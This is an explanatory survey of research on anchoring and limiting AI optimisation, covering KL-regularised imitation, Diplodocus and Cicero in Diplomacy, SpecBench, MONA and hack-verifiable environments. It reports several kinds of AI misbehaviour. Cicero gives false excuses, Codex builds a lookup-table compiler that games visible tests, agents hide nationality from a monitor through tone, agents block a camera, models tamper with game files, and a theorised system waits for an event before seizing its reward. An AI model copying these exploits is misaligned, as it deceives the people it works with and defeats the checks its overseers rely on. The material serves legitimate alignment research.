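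Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a capable system could use this gap to behave in ways the people it imitates never would. Their argument concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. One explanation might be that people will go on acting as they always have, and another that they will do so until some unprecedented event and then pursue maximum reward. Both fit everything people have done so far, so no amount of past data can distinguish them.

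The imitator must therefore give the second explanation some weight. If that explanation takes 20 more bits to describe than the first, it gets about a millionth of the weight. A system anchored to the imitator can wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward. This adds at most log(2<sup>20</sup>), or about 13.9 nats, to its total divergence from the imitator, however long the new behaviour lasts. More training data rules out events that have already occurred, but Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events that have not yet occurred become scarce only extremely slowly.

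An experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. Mixtral played a student, and a second system learned to play a teacher. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the teacher had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, which limited how far its behaviour could diverge from Mixtral's.

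With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the scoring program rated each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty replies take up very little space, so the teacher could collect many of them. It even switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more.

The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher pursued the same strategy with moderate success. That budget is enough to make the teacher always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly stay silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The system's behaviour was probably further from human behaviour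 than from Mixtral's.

Lengthening the conversation without raising the total budget did not make silence less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it made silence more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count the total divergence rather than the average per token, since even a small average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 25.6 nats over 256 tokens.

The experiment shows how easily a system can steer an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behaviour. It doesn't establish the more alarming part of the theory, where the system waits for a new event and then takes control of its own reward. The ideal imitator is impossible to build, and Cohen and colleagues call their reliance on it the main limitation of their negative results. They also say the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

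They don't recommend abandoning KL limits, and they find an alternative measure, total variation distance, to be worse. Under that measure, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference perfectly copies a trusted human.

Their remedy is a "pessimistic" imitator, which keeps every explanation of human behaviour that remains reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one plausible explanation gives an action a probability of 10 percent and another gives it 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. If the true explanation is among those the imitator keeps, any system close to the imitator is at least as close to the human.

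Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that these requests become rare over time. They could not test such an imitator because nobody knew how to compute one for a realistic task. They also accept that staying this close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

### Human-like search

Game programmers have also used anchoring to help programs cooperate with people, a purpose unrelated to safety. A program that trains only against itself may settle on conventions that no human uses. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a self-driving car that arrives at a four-way stop with a private rule about who goes first.

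Experiments in chess and Go showed that a search can stay close to human play and still make a program much stronger. One network, trained to imitate online chess players rated around 1900, predicted such players' moves 53.2 percent of the time. Adding a search of 50 simulations, guided by the network, raised this to 54.3 percent. With a much weaker pull toward the network's choices, accuracy fell to 52.4 percent. With some settings, the search won more than 90 percent of games against the network alone and also predicted human moves better.

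Search therefore doesn't always move a program away from human play. Strong human players look ahead too, and a network that only imitates their moves misses some of the moves they find by looking ahead.

### Diplodocus

Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, compete for 34 supply centres, and reveal their orders simultaneously. A player without allies rarely does well, but in the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

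*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, a program that Meta anchored to a network trained on human games. The anchor stayed fixed throughout self-play, unlike AlphaGo Zero's priors, which changed during training. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a fixed anchor in the cooperative card game Hanabi, also to stop the program from drifting from human conventions.

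Diplodocus used values of *λ* from 0.0001 to 0.1 to predict what the other players would do. To choose its own moves, it used 0.01 on the first turn and 0.0001 after that. At 0.0001, a score advantage of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to cancel a human preference of 22,000 to 1. On the first turn, the same preference required an advantage of 0.1. The program considered up to 30 sets of orders, which were proposed by a network trained through self-play. Its predictions of the other players therefore stayed much closer to human behaviour than its own choice of moves did.

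Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's other Diplomacy program, Cicero, describes several of Diplodocus's strategies in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but when Diplodocus played Germany, it built mainly fleets early in the game and concentrated on Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the plan depended on France not attacking from the west. Most people playing France left Germany alone because they saw a naval Germany as no threat.

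In one game as England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position. In another game, it moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres, then made a series of friendly but tactically useless moves. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and lowered his guard, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

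At least some of the program's unexpected play was a discovery about how to play well. Zijlstra now puts more effort into seizing safe areas such as Scandinavia when under attack, and found that this helped him keep up with the program in a tournament. He suspects the full German opening would improve his average result, but he still avoids it because he dislikes risking a game he might otherwise play well. The opening was also something of an exploit, since it worked partly because French players misjudged the threat.

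Reinforcement learning favours the highest average result, while experienced players often keep a safety margin against the worst results. Dharna and colleagues suggest that this difference in handling risk explains why human data didn't prevent the surprises. Diplodocus's anchor penalised unusual moves, but the penalty was tiny by the time Diplodocus chose its own orders.

### Did the anchor help cooperation?

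Meta tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The table also gives the programs' scores in separate games against a varied group of other programs. Seven equally strong players would each average 14 percent.

| Program | Use of human play in training | Score against humans | Score against programs |
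|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | Not tested | 15% |
| BRBot | Learns to beat a model of humans | 23% | 18% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker anchor | 26% | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger anchor | 27% | 28% |

DORA had reached a superhuman level in a two-player version of the game, so a general lack of skill alone does not explain its poor result here. DNVI began with networks trained on human games, but nothing in its later training kept it close to human play, and it drifted away as training continued. Its score suggests that starting from human play is not enough. Each program played only 50 games against humans, enough to separate Diplodocus from DORA but not from BRBot.

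Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three experts to review games without knowing which program had played. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, the most human-like, and the one they would most like to work with. But they disagreed about how well Diplodocus-High cooperated. One rated its ability to cooperate as low because the program fought on alone when attacked, while another thought it worked well with human players.

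Their comments also give a rough idea of whether a stronger anchor reduces surprises. One expert called Diplodocus-High "practical" and "boring". Another wrote that Diplodocus-Low, which had the weaker anchor in training, made moves that were stronger than a human's but that nobody would expect from a human. The third thought Diplodocus-Low very weak because it often left its own territory for doubtful adventures. In one game, it played England and its units were in Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh. The experts disagreed about whether Diplodocus-Low's unusual moves were good, and each had seen only seven games by each version. Still, the comments fit the idea that a stronger anchor gives more conventional play, and the tournament scores show no sign that it made Diplodocus-High weaker.

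### Cicero's apology

Cicero played the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its developers wanted its messages to match its plans, because players caught lying soon have no allies. According to Zijlstra, it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. Its message filter kept it silent when an honest message would have revealed a planned betrayal, and sometimes when an ally had rejected its proposal and suggested something less favourable.

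After making a move that an ally disliked, Cicero often opened the next round of talks with an apology if it still planned to work with them. It would send a message such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and claim that it would otherwise have changed its orders. The other player often accepted this as an honest mistake and continued to cooperate, which left Cicero better off than if it had kept the agreement. The excuse worked well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same person.

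Cicero's messages had to match its plans only for what it was about to do, so it could still stay silent and then give a false excuse for the silence. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the excuse from its training data, because human players often write something similar when they have failed to reply. If so, Cicero could deceive in this way because it stayed close to human behaviour. Neither a stricter anchor to human behaviour nor a best-of-*n* limit would have removed the excuse. If humans offered it after one silence in five, a system that chose the best of ten human-like messages could offer it after almost nine silences in ten.

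## Limited search and short horizons in language-model agents

A language-model agent has far more options than Cicero, which could only send messages and order pieces around a board. Such an agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by running commands, editing files and reading the results, often over many rounds. Its users usually judge the work by a score that captures only part of what they want. Developers can still limit how long the agent searches, or how far ahead rewards are counted during its training, and researchers have tested both limits.

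### Searching for code that passes the tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines, for a parser for a common data format, to about 110,000, for the core of an operating system. For each program, the agent receives a description and a set of visible tests that it can run repeatedly. A second set of tests stays hidden. Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test may require all three in one query.

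Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the difference between the two results:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

A program that fully met the description would pass all the visible and hidden tests, so its gap would be 0. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

The agent's work resembles a game-tree search. Each node is a complete version of the program, each branch is another round of editing, and the share of visible tests passed serves as the evaluation function. Zhao and colleagues compared three search strategies:

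- **AIDE** keeps a tree of versions and repeatedly extends the most promising one.
- **Linear** revises a single version again and again, and returns the last.
- **Autoresearch** also works along a single line, but keeps the version with the best visible score.

No strategy was best for every agent. With Anthropic's Claude Code, all three strategies left gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. With OpenAI's Codex, AIDE produced the best hidden score and Autoresearch produced the largest gap. With the open-source agent OpenCode, AIDE produced the largest gap.

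In one run, the search discarded a better program for a worse one. The task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. AIDE had found a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Codex then ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" only looked up the stored answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it because of its score on the visible tests. If the search had stopped before Codex made the table, it could have returned the genuine compiler.

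### Whether fewer steps would help

Zhao and colleagues also measured the gap after each step of the search. The typical gap always stayed above 0. For Codex and Claude Code, it started fairly small and grew in later steps. The worst cases persisted throughout the search and often got worse. Autoresearch kept the typical gap flatter than the other strategies did, but didn't close it.

An earlier study by the same team, published with *SpecBench*, found a clearer increase. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. They could see how fast each piece ran on its own, but the goal was to speed up the training of a whole neural network that used it. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

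A smaller search budget might therefore have prevented some of the worst results. KataGo, by contrast, became harder to exploit when it searched more. Its search aims at winning, which is exactly what its developers want, so extra search mostly corrects its mistakes. A programmer wants more than code that passes the visible tests, so extra search can also find programs that pass for the wrong reasons. The best-of-*n* bound offers little protection here because each new version builds on one the search has already selected. But stopping early would not have removed the gap and would have cut off some genuine improvements.

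The gap also measures more than reward hacking. Deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and the parts didn't work together, which could easily result from poor programming without any intent to cheat. Weaker models had larger gaps, even though nearly all the models passed almost every visible test. They may have been worse at building large programs.

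A program can score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones even if the model that wrote it did not game the visible tests. Another team had used Claude, under human supervision and with a different set of tests, to write a 186,000-line compiler. On Zhao and colleagues' tests, it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap arose because the compiler accepted faulty programs it should have rejected, a failure its developers' tests had never checked for.

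Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.21). Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap in the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap in the compiler task by 25 points.

### Smaller networks and coarser actions

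An older experiment tested more directly whether a restricted system exploits a faulty reward less. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulated environments, with nine faulty rewards. They described an agent's power to optimise as its "effective search space of policies", and varied it by changing the network's size, how finely the agent could control its actions, the noise in its observations, and its training time.

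In one environment, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys for everyone, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with smaller networks joined the motorway, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. This raised the average speed because a merging car slows down the many cars already on the motorway.

With five of the nine faulty rewards, more capable agents scored better on the reward but worse on the designers' goal. Finer control and longer training could also worsen performance on that goal. In four cases, once the network passed a certain size, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour and its performance on the goal dropped sharply.

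These results partly support restriction, since the less capable agents did less harm. They also show why a designer can't easily find a safe limit by experiment. If three small networks behave well, a slightly larger fourth may still cross the threshold, and the trend in the first three would not predict it.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found a threshold in language models. On coding tasks with a flawed evaluator, visible reward hacking appeared only in models that, when tested directly, also showed some grasp of how the evaluator differed from the real task. Model size isn't the only factor. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that additional reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent.

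In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' result. But Pan and colleagues trained their agents on the faulty reward itself, so more capable agents became better at exploiting it. The *SpecBench* agents received no such training, and their gaps include ordinary programming failures, which stronger models are better at avoiding.

### Training that looks one step ahead

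A designer can also shorten the training horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed one such method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by combining several steps that would not earn it separately.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it:

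ordinary target = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion of the step:

MONA target = reward now + overseer's approval of this step

The agent first works through the whole task as usual. The training program then splits the record into single steps. For each step, the overseer, which may be a person or another program, scores how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it led to. Training makes the action more or less likely based only on that step's score.

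Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns a reward of up to 0.1 for correct tests and up to 1 for passing them. The overseer checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they are thorough.

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Ordinary credit for writing these tests | MONA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
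| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent toward trivial tests because they make the second step easier. MONA gives trivial and thorough tests the same credit, so the agent gains nothing by writing trivial ones, even though the overseer can't tell the two apart.

An agent trained with MONA can still learn long plans if the overseer sees how each step helps. The overseer's approval works like the evaluation function in a one-ply search, and without it such a short horizon would risk something like the horizon effect. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval leads to the best possible policy. If the approval instead reflects how well some expert would do after each action, the agent scores at least as well as that expert, so MONA doesn't limit it to imitation.

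### Three tests of MONA

The first test closely followed the example above. The agent, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, wrote ten tests for each problem and then a solution. Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much. They used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list, and although it earned a lower score in training, it did better on separate, high-quality tests.

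The second test used simulated loan applications. The agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

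The ordinary agent exceeded this ceiling while rarely triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Its results became much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. This change did not affect the MONA agent, which scored close to 0.4.

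The monitor's penalty did not cause the hidden code. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third test used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the game when it detected the first box going in. However, an agent that blocked the camera could push in both. If pushing in one box takes 5 moves, and blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 20, the agent earns 0.95 points for the first and 1.80 for the second.

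*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the project's released data, that neural-network agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. Agents trained with MONA did not cheat, and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of cases. MONA also corrected an agent that cheated every time at the start of training.

Farquhar and colleagues then varied the horizon in a simpler version of the agent and found that longer horizons made cheating more likely. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, cheating appeared only at longer horizons. A designer who doesn't know how many moves the shortest exploit takes can't calculate the safe horizon from these results and has to guess cautiously.

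All three tests were small, and the two with language models had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues designed the tests to bring out multi-step cheating, so they show that MONA can prevent it, but not how often that would matter in ordinary use.

### What a short horizon costs and misses

MONA prevents useful unexpected strategies as well as harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo's move 37 would be hard or impossible to reach with MONA, because an overseer would not have seen the move's value in advance. They saw MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people could no longer judge, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they considered usually detectable and limited in the harm they could do.

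MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the coding test, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. That program earns its reward immediately, so shortening the horizon doesn't reduce the agent's incentive to write it. Codex's lookup table was the same kind of exploit. In *SpecBench*, one step on a compiler task could last 20 minutes, which may be long enough to write such a table. MONA's steps therefore have to be small enough for an overseer to check each one properly.

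The approval must also not depend on results. In another version of the loan test, the overseer based its approval of a summary on the decision a second, unchanging model made after reading it. The agent learned to sway that model through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the decisions. The horizon was still one step, but the approval now carried information about later success.

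Even a correct set-up does not provide the guarantee that a shield does. An agent can take the first step of an exploit for some other reason, then find the rest within its horizon. It also still gains from misleading the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues think an accidental exploit is much less dangerous than one that training actively searches for, which is plausible, but they could not prove it.

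Heath followed up the camera test with a less ideal overseer. The original approval came from a calculation of the intended solution, which a designer would not have in a harder problem. Heath replaced that calculation with simple programs that had learned from examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but did what the designers wanted only 11.9 percent of the time.

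This may be weak evidence about MONA, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have made the agent more useful, or brought the cheating back.

### Intended and actual actions

Limiting an agent's search or horizon does not change which actions are available to it. A chess engine can take only the actions its designer has in mind. AlphaZero's network, for example, has no output for any action except a chess move. An agent that plays through a computer's command line may also be able to open the file that stores the position. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some reasoning models told to beat a chess engine altered the game instead of playing it. Limiting how many chess moves such a model considers would not restrict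 its ability to alter the game.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this environment-level exploitation. Its other examples include rewriting tests and tampering with the tools that record an agent's behaviour.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built a test around the difference. They took text versions of games and puzzles and gave the models access to a simulated file system:

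actual actions = game actions ∪ file actions

In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, a player never has more than three legal moves. The file system adds commands to list, read, move, write and decrypt files, with countless possible arguments. Roth and colleagues planted shortcuts in these files and automatically recorded when a model used one. They tested 12 models on 21 games, and in each run a model played three games in a row.

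| Planted shortcut | Average share of runs in which a model used it |
|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| A hidden file with the solution | 12.7% |
| A file that adds text to what the opponent sees | 3.8% |

The average over all four was 17.2 percent, and individual models ranged from 8.5 to 28.5 percent. These rates don't show how often models cheat in normal use, because Roth and colleagues planted the shortcuts for models to find. The rates also include cases where a model opened a file with the solution or the opponent's instructions but didn't use it.

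Models used the shortcuts more often when the puzzles were harder. One way Roth and colleagues made the word game Wordle harder was to allow fewer guesses. Restricting the intended actions while leaving the shortcuts open may therefore make models more likely to use them.

Short tests can also miss the problem. In runs of ten Wordle games with memory carried over between games, models often played several games fairly before they first used the hidden solution, and after that they almost always used it again.

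Telling a model not to cheat is a soft restriction, and it works unreliably. In the tests by Roth and colleagues, explicit prohibitions reduced shortcuts but did not eliminate them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces figures from the evaluation organisation METR, which tried several wordings in 2025. Reward hacking occurred in 80 percent of attempts with the original instructions, 70 percent with "Please do not reward hack", and 95 percent when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

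Removing the file commands would have blocked all four shortcuts, and nobody needs them to play Wordle. But a coding agent needs such commands, so its developers have to decide which files it may read or change. If they protect the test files but leave a working compiler on the machine, the agent can still build a table of answers.
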